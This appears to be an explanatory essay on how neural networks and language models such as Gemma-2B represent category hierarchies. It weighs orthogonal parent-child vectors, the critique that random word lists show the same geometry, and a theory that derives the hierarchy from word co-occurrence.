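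The match with human naming did not last. By 8,000 epochs, the same rule gave "robin" for the robin and a subordinate name for every other item, whereas most adults would still say "bird". But the basic-level names remained the most active. Rogers and McClelland treat higher activation as a stand-in for faster responses, so on that measure the network still matches people, who confirm basic-level names fastest.

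This advantage arises because learning carries over between similar items. When the network learns to answer "tree" for the oak, it also becomes more likely to answer "tree" for the pine, which has a similar representation. The same carryover interferes with learning "oak", because it makes the network more likely to give that answer for the pine, where it is wrong. "Plant" is correct for both trees and flowers, but their representations are less alike, so less learning carries over between them.

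The same account predicts how the names compete as someone recognises a picture. According to *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, "animal" becomes active before "bird", but the activation of "bird" then rises faster. This would explain why "animal" does better when people have very little time. In the same study, people spotted an animal faster than a bird in briefly flashed natural scenes.

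Damage to the network has a similar effect. When Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the trained weights, activation fell faster for basic-level names than for superordinate ones. With heavy damage, the network was better at producing "animal" than "bird", as were the patients with semantic dementia.

### The role of word frequency

Much of the basic-level advantage in this simulation came from word frequency. When Rogers and McClelland made all names equally frequent, the basic-level names kept only a slight lead, which became negligible after about 2,000 epochs. This was a severe test, because "animal" applies to thirteen of the items and "robin" to only one, so equal frequency required pairing the robin with "robin" thirteen times as often as with "animal".

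In this version, the name the network learned first depended on how typical the item was. It learned "bird" before "sparrow" for the sparrow, a typical bird, but "penguin" before "bird" for the penguin. Across the sixteen items, typicality had a correlation of −0.82 with how much earlier the network learned the subordinate name than the more general one. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn found the same exception in people, and here it arises without any difference in word frequency.

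Rogers and McClelland then kept the names equally frequent and changed the features. When they left only the features that separate plants from animals, the network learned superordinate names fastest. It learned basic-level names slightly ahead of the others when members of each basic-level group shared features but groups within the same superordinate category had none in common. When they assigned features at random, it learned subordinate names first.

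Basic-level naming can therefore arise without a difference in frequency if the features are grouped at that level. But the data that produced this result had no features shared across a superordinate. In the toy world this would mean setting a to zero, the only case in which the superordinate split loses its lead. With the original features, which do produce broad-first learning, removing the difference in frequency also removed most of the basic-level advantage. Rogers and McClelland suggest that this happened because they had assigned the features somewhat arbitrarily and the basic-level groups were not distinctive enough.

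They see frequency more as an effect than a cause. On their view, people say "dog" often because the word comes to mind easily, and that frequency then strengthens the advantage. This is plausible for the people who produce the text, but for a language model, the word frequencies are already set in the text it is trained on.

Frequency of exposure also reproduces the effect of expertise. Rogers and McClelland trained one network on eight times as many examples of birds as of fish. After 8,000 epochs it output "robin", "canary", "sparrow" and "penguin" for the birds, but still "fish" for every fish. A network trained mainly on fish showed the opposite pattern. More training on birds makes their representations more distinct, so their names interfere less with each other. This fits Tanaka and Taylor's results for birdwatchers.

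### How text differs from the feature table

The exact solution assumes linear units and an input that does not indicate which items are alike. Language models meet neither condition. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026), which tests the theory in language models, points out that they also use *attention*, a mechanism that combines information from different positions in a text. The assumption of linear units is probably the least serious difference, since the Rumelhart network has non-linear units and still learns broad distinctions first.

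The data differ more. Saxe and colleagues' network receives a complete and correct list of an item's features every time it sees the item. A sentence about a dog may mention only one or two of its features, and writers have little reason to mention that it has skin. Both small networks also take only the most specific items as inputs, and "animal" appears in the Rumelhart network only as an output. In text, "animal", "dog" and "poodle" each appear in their own contexts, so a model can learn about "animal" directly as well as through particular kinds of animal.

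The theory also assumes that all items are equally common. If the two kinds of dog in the toy world appeared ten times as often as everything else, the strongest mode would be almost entirely about dogs. The network would learn what dogs are like before it learned much about the other animals or the furniture. Rogers and McClelland saw a related effect when they made dogs eight times as frequent as each of the other mammals. Early in training, their network activated "dog" for a goat, much as young children call other animals dogs. In ordinary text "dog" is much more common than "poodle" or "mammal", so a language model could learn a basic-level category early simply because its name is common.

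## Orthogonal parent and child directions in Gemma and LLaMA

When a linear network learns a balanced table of features, each parent category's vector is at right angles to the difference between that vector and each child's vector. Park and colleagues predicted the same geometry for language models without considering how the models learn. They asked how adding a vector for "animal" to a model's context vector should change its predictions, and derived the required angles from that. They then looked for those angles in Gemma-2B and in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

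### Moving the context vector

The argument starts from the softmax formula. If we divide the probability of one token by the probability of another, the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

Adding a vector v to the context vector therefore changes these log odds by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the context. This is why moving towards animals in the four-word example left the odds of "dog" against "cat" unchanged.

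Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had already applied this to concepts expressed by pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" for gender or "king" and "roi" for language. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change into both French and Russian at once.

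Each of these concepts has two directions. The word direction for gender is the difference between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". The context direction is the difference between context vectors, such as those for "She is the" and "He is the", and adding it makes "queen" more likely. The two directions can differ because only the context direction for gender has to be orthogonal to the word direction for language, so that adding it doesn't affect the choice of language.

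Suppose we choose coordinates in which the word directions of all separable concepts are orthogonal. Moving along the word direction for gender then doesn't change the language, so this direction can also serve as the context direction for gender. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that the two directions coincide in such coordinates if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. They call the corresponding way of measuring angles a *causal inner product*.

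To find such coordinates, they assume that knowing the value of one concept for a random token barely helps us predict the value of a separable concept. For example, knowing that a token is French barely helps us predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. They draw the token uniformly from the vocabulary, regardless of how often it appears in text.

Whitening is one transformation that fits this assumption, but there are others. Stretching the space by different amounts along the separable directions keeps those directions orthogonal but can change other angles. For Gemma-2B, this means choosing 2,048 stretch factors. Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

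They tested whitening on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, and most separable pairs came out nearly orthogonal. The unwhitened vectors also did fairly well in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B the angles between them did not reflect meaning. The team tentatively suggests this is because Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens as to predict them.

### What an animal vector should do

"Animal" has no opposite the way "king" has "queen", so Park and colleagues define a category by the set of tokens that belong to it. One category is nested inside another if all its tokens also belong to the other. A direction represents "animal" if adding it to any context vector makes animals more likely without changing any concept that is separable from "animal" or nested inside it.

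Mammals and birds are both kinds of animal. If adding the "animal" direction made mammals more likely relative to birds, that direction would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

In a 2025 talk, Park and colleagues illustrated the consequences with four words: "flower", "car", "tiger" and "dog". Adding the animal direction must not change the odds of "tiger" against "dog", so both words must have the same dot product with it. "Flower" and "car", which are both outside the category, must also have the same dot product as each other, and it must be lower than that of the animals. If we shift the origin so that words outside the category have a dot product of zero, every animal has the same positive dot product, b.

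The same shift has to do this for every category. Each category adds one linear equation, and the origin's position in Gemma-2B has 2,048 unknowns, so a solution exists for up to 2,048 categories if their directions are linearly independent. In practice, the team uses the average word vector as the origin, which puts a random word's score close to zero.

So far, only the direction of the "animal" vector is defined. Park and colleagues set its length to b. Each animal's dot product with the vector then equals the vector's squared length, so every animal projects onto the tip of the vector and everything else projects onto the origin. Fixing the lengths this way makes it meaningful to subtract one category's vector from another's.

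### Deriving the right angle

Let a be the animal vector and m the mammal vector, with squared lengths A and M. These are the dot products of three kinds of token with each vector and with the step from "animal" to "mammal":

| Token | With m | With a | With m − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal, such as "dog" | M | A | M − A |
| Other animal, such as "robin" | 0 | A | −A |
| Anything else, such as "chair" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

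Adding m − a to a context vector raises the odds of mammals against other animals, without changing the odds between two mammals, between two other animals or between two things that are not animals. It therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. This contrast is nested inside "animal", so adding a must not change it. In coordinates where word and context directions coincide, that requires

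a · (m − a) = 0

which is hierarchical orthogonality.

The last step depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "robin" and "chair" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The animal vector (1, 0) gives them scores of 1, 1 and 0, and the mammal vector (0, 1) gives them 1, 0 and 0. Both vectors change the odds exactly as the definition requires and have the right length. But the step from "animal" to "mammal" is (−1, 1), at 135 degrees to the animal vector. "Dog" and "robin" differ along (0, 1), so here the word direction for the contrast is not the same as its context direction. This dependence on coordinates is consistent with the team's finding that the right angles in Gemma disappear without whitening.

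This orthogonality implies others. The "animal" vector has the same dot product, A, with the vectors for "mammal" and "bird", so it is orthogonal to the difference between them. The vector from "plant" to "animal" is also orthogonal to that difference. Successive vectors down a branch, such as those from "organism" to "animal" and from "animal" to "mammal", are orthogonal to each other too.

A category's vector is therefore its parent's vector plus a step at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is longer than its parent's. If the animal vector has length 3 and the step to "mammal" has length 4, the mammal vector has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the animal vector.

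Park and colleagues apply this result to *sparse autoencoders*, tools that researchers use to break a model's vectors into interpretable features. The vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" point in similar directions, so they may be hard to tell apart as separate features. The steps between categories, such as the step from "animal" to "mammal", should be easier to separate.

### Why sibling categories form a triangle

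The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" all have the same dot product with the animal vector, so they lie in a flat region perpendicular to it. This does not determine how they are arranged within that region.

If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on a straight line with "bird" in the middle, moving the context along the line to favour "fish" over "bird" would also favour "bird" over "mammal", so no such move could make fish more likely while keeping the odds of mammals against birds fixed. If the vectors form a triangle, a move perpendicular to the side between "mammal" and "bird" can do this. Park and colleagues conclude that if a model can produce every possible set of probabilities for the three categories, their vectors must form a triangle.

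Four categories form a tetrahedron by the same argument, and larger sets form its higher-dimensional equivalents. These shapes are called *simplices*. When the team plotted Gemma's word vectors for mammals, birds and fish, the words clustered around the corners of a triangle perpendicular to the animal vector.

Park and colleagues suggest that one way to tell a natural set of categories from an arbitrary set, such as dog, sandwich and running, is to test whether the probabilities can be varied freely. But a model can presumably make any of those three words likely too, so the test rules out few arbitrary sets. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* goes further and argues that both the simplices and the right angles are trivial in high-dimensional spaces.

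### Estimating the vectors

To test the theory, Park and colleagues needed vectors for real categories. For each WordNet synset, they collected the words in all the synsets below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept only categories with at least 50 words, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

A word with several meanings can belong to several categories. "Crane", for example, counts as both a bird and a machine. If the theory held exactly, "crane" would have to count as a bird just as much as "robin" does.

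A category's vector should give its members high scores and also similar ones. The average of the members' vectors can satisfy the first condition without the second, and when the team tried it, the scores varied more. They instead used a form of *linear discriminant analysis*, a standard method for finding a direction that separates groups. It multiplies the average by the inverse of the members' covariance matrix, which records how much the members vary in each direction:

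d = C⁻¹μ / ‖C⁻¹μ‖,  category vector = (d · μ) d

Here μ is the average of the members' whitened vectors, C is their covariance matrix, and the double bars stand for length. The second formula sets the vector's length to the members' average score along d.

Suppose the average is (2, 2), and the members have a variance of 0.1 in the first number and 1 in the second, with no correlation. Multiplying the average by the inverse of the covariance matrix gives (20, 2), so the direction depends mostly on the first number, where the members vary less. The category vector is about (2.18, 0.22).

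In Gemma-2B the covariance matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, but a category may have only 50 words. A matrix calculated from so few words would show no variation in most directions. The team therefore used a standard correction that blends the measured covariance with an equal spread in every direction.

### Tests on held-out words

Some direction will fit almost any small group of words, so Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. They divided each score by the vector's squared length, so in theory the category's members should score 1 and other words 0.

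For most noun categories, the held-out members' scores averaged close to 1, and those of random words averaged close to 0. Randomly reassigning the word vectors removed the effect. Verbs in Gemma and nouns in LLaMA-3 gave similar results. The categories can therefore be read from the word vectors. The test may be easier than it sounds, because the lists include variants such as "dog", "dogs" and "Dog", and "dogs" is not very demanding as a held-out word if "dog" is in the 70% that were not held out.

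If the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" share the animal vector as a component, they should be more similar than the vectors for two categories from distant parts of WordNet. Park and colleagues plotted the cosine between every pair of noun categories as a heatmap, beside a second heatmap of how few links separate each pair in WordNet. The two showed the same broad pattern of related groups. Similarity between parent and child is weak evidence, because the child's words are also the parent's words and the same vectors go into both estimates. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have few words in common, so their similarity is more informative.

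To test the main prediction, the team calculated the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy in both Gemma and LLaMA-3, and also for verbs. Successive parent-to-child differences along a branch were nearly orthogonal too. The team checked these results using random parents, shuffled vectors and separate samples of words for parent and child.

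Nava and Wyart get nearly the same angles from a model of word co-occurrence alone, so right angles do not by themselves show that a language model uses the hierarchy as the definition describes.

### Adding the plant-to-animal vector

The definition is about what happens when we add a vector to the context, and Park and colleagues tested this for three pairs of contrasts. In one, they took the vector from "plant" to "animal", scaled it to length 1 and calculated how adding it would change two sets of log odds. The first set compared animal words with plant words, and the second compared reptile words with mammal words. The table gives the average change over all pairs of words, with standard deviations:

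| Vector added | Change in that contrast | Contrast nested inside it | Change in the nested contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 in the log odds multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average change for reptiles against mammals is almost zero. The length of the added vector is arbitrary, and doubling it would double every number in the table, so only the relative size of the two changes matters.

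The definition requires that adding the vector leave the odds of the reptile against the mammal unchanged for every pair of words, but in Gemma they stay the same only on average. Adding the vector more than triples the odds for a pair one standard deviation above the average, and cuts them to less than a third of their original value for a pair one standard deviation below.

By the softmax formula, adding a vector changes the log odds between two words by the dot product of that vector with the difference between the two word vectors. This change is the same for any context, so the team did not need to run the model on any text. The results are another measurement of the geometry of the word vectors, and they don't show whether Gemma would write sensibly about animals after the change.

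The calculation also reuses the words that produced the vectors, because here the team estimated them from every word in each category instead of 70%. The estimator is designed to find a direction along which all animals, including the mammals and reptiles, have similar scores, so it was likely to give the two groups similar averages. The held-out words are better evidence that such directions extend beyond the words used to find them.

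For gender, Park, Choe and Veitch had also looked at predictions over the whole vocabulary. LLaMA-2's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. A similar test for categories would add the animal vector to a context such as "I have a" and check which words become likely.

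Such a test matters because the odds between two words can be misleading. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, which shares three authors with the work on categories, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out that these odds can stay fixed while a third word takes probability from both. In one example, they added a vector to make Gemma-3-4B replace plain verbs such as "maintain" with third-person forms such as "maintains". This eventually worked, but along the way much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to".

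They propose changing the context vector in small steps and adjusting the direction at each step to the words that currently have high probability under the model. Whitening uses a covariance of the word vectors that weights every token equally, whereas the new method weights each token by its current probability. The two covariances are the same when every token is equally likely, which is far from true in ordinary text. In the team's tests on verb forms, translation and pictures of objects, the new method changed unrelated predictions less. Those tests did not cover parent and child categories, so it is unclear how well a fixed animal vector would preserve the ratio between the probabilities of mammals and birds.

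### Limits of the theory

If exact category vectors exist, the theorem says they must be orthogonal in the ways described, but it gives no reason to expect a model to have them. Park and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce exact ones, so they test experimentally whether an approximate version holds.

The restriction to single tokens excludes some ordinary words as well as longer names. LLaMA-2, for example, splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no unembedding vector for the whole word. A single token can also be part of several words. In LLaMA-2, the token for the French word "bas" is also the first piece of "basalt" and "basil", which adds noise to its vector that the team could not remove.

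Whitening the unembedding vectors doesn't reveal the geometry of earlier layers, which Park and colleagues leave as an open question. Sakata and colleagues later studied hidden states, and *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports nearly orthogonal steps from parent to child throughout the hidden layers.

The theorem's main limitation for studying the basic level is that it treats the step from "animal" to "dog" exactly like the step from "dog" to "poodle". It determines the angles of these steps but not their lengths, so a privileged level could still appear in the lengths.

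Suppose the animal vector has a squared length of 4, the step to "dog" adds 12 and the step to "poodle" adds 2. The cosine is then 0.50 between "animal" and "dog" and 0.94 between "dog" and "poodle", which is the kind of jump a basic level should produce. If each step adds 7 instead, the cosines are 0.60 and 0.78, a much smaller jump. In both cases every step is at right angles to its parent's vector, so a test of orthogonality cannot distinguish them.

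## Whether random categories show the same geometry

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle. The right angles between parent and child categories might therefore appear even for meaningless categories. Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots make this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which they posted on a forum in December 2024 and on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025. They call Park and colleagues' results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

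They are largely right about the angles and the triangles. But when a category is real, words that weren't used to estimate its vector still score highly on it, which doesn't happen with random categories.

### Feelings, nonsense and untrained vectors

The objection first appeared in a shorter forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Its experiments reuse Park and colleagues' code for Gemma-2B with new word lists from ChatGPT. Six lists cover joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Another five each contain around a hundred unrelated words. One of these, "random 1", begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

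The nonsense lists produced much the same plots as the animal lists. In two dimensions they showed the same right angle as "animal" and "mammal", and in three dimensions their words clustered around the corners of a simplex. Golechha and colleagues later replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, like those of a model before training. After whitening, the animal lists still produced right angles and simplices with these random vectors.

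A rough calculation, which neither team gives, explains the clusters. Suppose a category's vector is the average of 100 random word vectors with 2,048 numbers each, so that each word contributes a hundredth of the average. If we divide each score by the category vector's squared length, the 100 words score about 1 and all other words about 0. The standard deviation in both groups is about √(100/2,048) = 0.22, so the groups are more than four standard deviations apart, although the words have nothing in common. A new word chosen the same way would score about 0. The plots for the animal and nonsense categories both include the words that produced the vectors, so they would show clusters whether or not those words were related.

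One reader of the first post suspected that ChatGPT's lists were not random enough and drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. The random tokens also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than for animals. This makes sense if animal words have something in common, because their vectors then cancel less when averaged. The words in ChatGPT's lists also have something in common, since nearly all of them name concrete things.

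In the first post's emotion plot, joy appears to be at right angles to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park replied on the forum that the plot used only the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, so it gave no information about the vector for joy. Park then estimated vectors for both joy and sadness from the same emotion lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, which is an angle of 47 degrees rather than 90.

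A cosine of 0.22 is about ten times the typical size for random vectors with 2,048 dimensions, so the joy and sadness vectors are clearly related. Park and colleagues' theory predicts a positive cosine here because joy and sadness are both emotions, so their vectors should share the emotion vector. Golechha and colleagues worry that if opposites don't point in opposite directions, researchers cannot steer a model both ways along one direction. In the theory, however, the vector for steering from sadness to joy is the joy vector minus the sadness vector.

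### Why nested lists produce right angles

Golechha and colleagues explain the right angles with a made-up vocabulary of six letters, each with a vector of six numbers. Whitening makes the six vectors orthogonal, and we can set their lengths to 1. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", while d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". If each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The test of hierarchical orthogonality then gives:

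blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

These meaningless categories pass perfectly, and they would pass just as well if the original vectors were random. Golechha and colleagues add the members' vectors instead of averaging them, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. But Park and colleagues set a vector's length by a rule that turns the sum into the average, so the argument holds for their vectors.

It also holds for any nested lists. Suppose the parent has n words and the child has any m of them, and all the words have orthogonal vectors of length 1. Then:

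parent · child = m/(nm) = 1/n

parent · parent = n/n² = 1/n

The two are equal, so the parent's vector is orthogonal to the step from parent to child, whichever words belong to the child. For the same reason, the parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors of two arbitrary children, and successive steps down a branch are orthogonal to each other.

The identity holds as long as the word vectors all have the same length and every pair has the same dot product, even if they aren't orthogonal. It therefore covers the earlier four-word example, in which whitening gave every pair a cosine of −1/3. Park and colleagues accept that nested lists lead to right angles and explain why in an appendix to the revised paper.

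Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its word vectors orthogonal, but Golechha and colleagues argue that it comes close enough. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma. After whitening, the cosines between real word vectors are typically about this size. If all the whitened vectors had the same length, the root mean square of their cosines would be almost exactly 0.022, the lowest possible for so many vectors in so few dimensions. Some pairs, such as "dog" and "cat", can still have much higher cosines, but a list of unrelated words behaves almost like the six letters.

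The definition of a causal inner product does not prevent random categories from showing the same geometry. It requires separable concepts to be orthogonal but allows other concepts to be orthogonal too, so a transformation that makes nearly everything orthogonal also satisfies it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this weakens the earlier evidence from pairs such as gender and language, since even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in such a high-dimensional space.

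The simplices are even easier to produce. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and random points almost never do. Golechha and colleagues add that a random vector will almost never fall inside the shape formed by the vectors for other categories, unless the number of categories is astronomically large. In the revised paper, Park and colleagues moved the theorem about simplices and the picture of the animal triangle to appendices. In reply, Park emphasizes a different prediction, that words should gather at the corners, and acknowledges that in practice they are slightly dispersed. The calculation with 100 random vectors shows that even this prediction has to be checked with words that were not used to produce the corners.

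Golechha and colleagues suggest that a cosine would count as evidence only if it were clearly smaller than the 1/√d expected by chance. That would be hard to show, because the values expected by chance and under the theory are both near 0. A better control would be a case where those values differ.

### The controls and what they measure

In the first version of their paper, from June 2024, Park and colleagues tested held-out words and drew heatmaps of similarity between categories, but they did not use random parents or shuffled vectors. They added both controls in a second version that October. Park agreed with the critics that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and described the new ones as a response. The controls came after the first post but before the longer one, in which Golechha and colleagues do not discuss them.

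In one control, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine was then far from 0, which they took as evidence that the right angles are not just a product of high dimension. But any two unrelated vectors would give the same result. If the parent vector p and the child vector c are orthogonal and equally long, then p · (c − p) is −|p|² and c − p is √2 times as long as p, so the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

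*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* similarly objects that the contrast largely reduces to a random category's vector having nonzero length. The control does show that a child's vector overlaps with its real parent's, but this is bound to happen when the parent category includes all the child's words.

Shuffling is a better control. Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the vectors among the words, so "dog" might receive the vector for "sandwich". The list for "mammal" was still part of the list for "animal". In the resulting heatmap, parents and children were still similar, but siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" became nearly orthogonal.

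Both results follow from averaging. If the word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between a parent and a child with a fraction f of its words is √f, which is 0.71 for a child half the parent's size. The cosine between siblings with no words in common is 0. In the heatmap for real vectors, similarity between siblings is therefore better evidence than similarity between parent and child that related categories have related vectors.

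Shuffled vectors also kept the right angle between a parent and the step to its child, as the identity for nested lists requires. Park and colleagues then broke the nesting by estimating each category's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so the child's sample included words missing from the parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for shuffled ones. They point out that −0.2 is far from the value expected for random vectors in so many dimensions, and they conclude that the right angles in Gemma reflect meaning.

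The shift to −0.2 can also be worked out by counting words. Suppose the parent has 100 words with orthogonal vectors of length 1 and the child has 50 of them. The samples then contain 70 and 35 words, and on average they have 0.7 × 0.7 × 50 = 24.5 words in common:

| Quantity | Full nested lists | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| parent · child | 50/(100 × 50) = 0.010 | 24.5/(70 × 35) = 0.010 |
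| parent · parent | 1/100 = 0.010 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| child · child | 1/50 = 0.020 | 1/35 = 0.029 |
| Cosine between the parent and the step to the child | 0 | −0.24 |

Sampling makes the parent's vector longer, because fewer words cancel in the average, but leaves its dot product with the child's vector the same. The step to the child therefore points slightly backwards along the parent's vector. More generally, if each sample contains a fraction q of the words and the parent's list is r times as long as the child's, the cosine is approximately:

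−(1 − q) / √(1 + r − 2q)

For a child with a tenth of its parent's words, this gives −0.10. Meaningless categories of various sizes would therefore be expected to give a typical value of about −0.2. This is only an approximation, which Park and colleagues do not give. It uses simple averages and ignores their correction for how much the members of a category vary.

### What the real categories have in common

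Unlike random lists, real categories pass this last control, so the two differ. The simplest explanation is that the members of a real category share a direction.

To see how this would work, suppose we add the same animal component, with a squared length of 0.1, to the vectors of all 100 words. Averaging keeps the shared component intact while the words' individual parts mostly cancel, so it matters less which words are missing from the sample. We can also divide the animals into two natural groups of 50 and give each group a further component of its own, again with a squared length of 0.1 and at right angles to everything else. With separate 70% samples, the same calculation gives:

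| Parent | Child | Cosine between the parent and the step to the child |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated words | Any 50 of them | −0.24 |
| 100 animals with one shared component | Any 50 of them | −0.08 |
| 100 animals in two natural groups | One of the groups | −0.04 |

In the middle row, the child is an arbitrary half of the animals, yet the angle is almost as close to a right angle as it is for the natural group. With a larger shared component, it would be closer still. The control can distinguish animals from a random list, but it can hardly distinguish mammals from an arbitrary selection of animals. Park and colleagues did not test arbitrary subsets of real categories. Such a test would show directly how much the right angle depends on the child being a natural group.

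When the vectors are simple averages, a right angle means that the child's members score as highly on the parent's vector, on average, as the parent's members in general. If typical birds score higher on the bird vector than atypical ones, a list of robins and sparrows would fail this test by scoring too high, and a list of penguins and ostriches by scoring too low. Discriminant analysis favours similar scores within a category, so a near-perfect right angle may arise because the method has evened out differences in typicality, not because the model represents all birds as equally good examples.

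The best evidence for a shared direction is still that real word vectors pass the test on held-out words and shuffled ones fail it. Golechha and colleagues claim on a conference slide that random concepts follow the "exact same geometry" as real ones. This is true of their pictures, but the results on held-out words and the similarity between siblings contradict it as a general claim.

Even so, finding a shared direction is a much weaker result than finding a special code for hierarchy. Animal words could share a direction because people use them in similar contexts, which would fit the results that Nava and Wyart get from co-occurrence alone.

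Nested word lists can also create the appearance of a basic level in the lengths of the steps or in the similarity between levels. Suppose a parent has 200 unrelated words, its child has 20 of them and the grandchild has 10 of those. The cosine is √(20/200) = 0.32 between parent and child, and √(10/20) = 0.71 between child and grandchild. If the three categories were "animal", "dog" and "hunting dog", this would look like the jump in similarity that a basic level should produce, but it comes entirely from the sizes of the lists. A fair comparison would estimate every category's vector from the same number of words and use different words for each level. Unrelated words would then give a cosine of about 0 at every step, and any jump would have to come from the vectors themselves.

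## Deriving the hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Real categories share directions that random word lists lack, and the simplest explanation is that people use related words in similar contexts. In May 2026, Nava and Wyart turned this explanation into a theory that predicts the geometry of whole branches of WordNet from how often words appear near one another in Wikipedia. Gemma-2B's word vectors match the prediction far better than shuffled vectors do. However, the theory treats every step of the hierarchy alike, so it cannot explain a basic level.

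### From counts to vectors

The theory builds on *word2vec*, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word. It is trained to distinguish word pairs that occur near each other in real text from pairs drawn at random. It scores each pair by the dot product of the two words' vectors.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which scores are best. Suppose "dog" and "bark" occur together 300 times in the real pairs and 100 times in the random ones. The odds that such a pair is real are then 3 to 1. Word2vec treats the dot product as the logarithm of these odds, so the best dot product is log 3, or about 1.10. If there are as many random pairs as real ones, the best dot product for any words i and j is

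PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words consists of i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word on its own. This quantity, *pointwise mutual information*, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance.

Vectors with a few hundred numbers cannot reproduce the PMI of every pair in a vocabulary of thousands, so training has to settle for an approximation. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found out which one by solving a simplified version of word2vec. In their version, the best dot product is

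M*(i, j) = 2 × [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

M* is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that do so three times as often. It stays between −2 and 2, whereas PMI is minus infinity for words that never occur together. Vectors fitted directly to PMI solved only 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Vectors fitted to M* solved 66.3%, close to word2vec's 68.0%.

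We get vectors from the table of M* values using its *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector assigns a number to each word. If we replace each word's number with the sum of all the words' numbers, weighted by their M* values with that word, every number is multiplied by the same constant, called the *eigenvalue*.

For example, suppose "dog" and "cat" each have an M* value of 2 with themselves and 1 with each other. Multiplying the pattern (1, 1) by M* gives (3, 3), so its eigenvalue is 3. Multiplying (1, −1) by M* leaves it unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. Karkada and colleagues show that each eigenvector, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one number in every word's vector. This gives (1.22, 0.71) for "dog" and (1.22, −0.71) for "cat". The dot product of each vector with itself is 2, and their dot product with each other is 1, which matches the original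 M* values.

If each vector can hold only d numbers, the best choice is the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. With only one number, "dog" and "cat" would both get 1.22, so the vectors would no longer distinguish them. The model also learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues first during training, much as Saxe and colleagues' network learns its strongest modes first.

The proof makes simplifying assumptions, for instance that each word has the same vector whether it is the target or the neighbour, and that errors on rare and common pairs count equally. On Wikipedia, the first three principal components of the resulting vectors correspond to biography, government and geography. The strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary are therefore topics, and a taxonomy appears only when we restrict the analysis to its words.

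### How co-occurrence falls with distance

Nava and Wyart assume that the average M* of two words depends only on how many links separate them in WordNet. To test this, they took the November 2023 English Wikipedia, kept only nouns that appear in WordNet, and counted pairs up to 16 nouns apart, giving closer pairs more weight. They then sampled 5,000 pairs at each WordNet distance from zero to six links.

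The average fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted the curve

f(distance) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance)

Each extra link therefore divides the average M* by about 3.4. The last column converts the fitted values back into how often such words occur together compared with chance:

| Links apart | Example | Fitted M* | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
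| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
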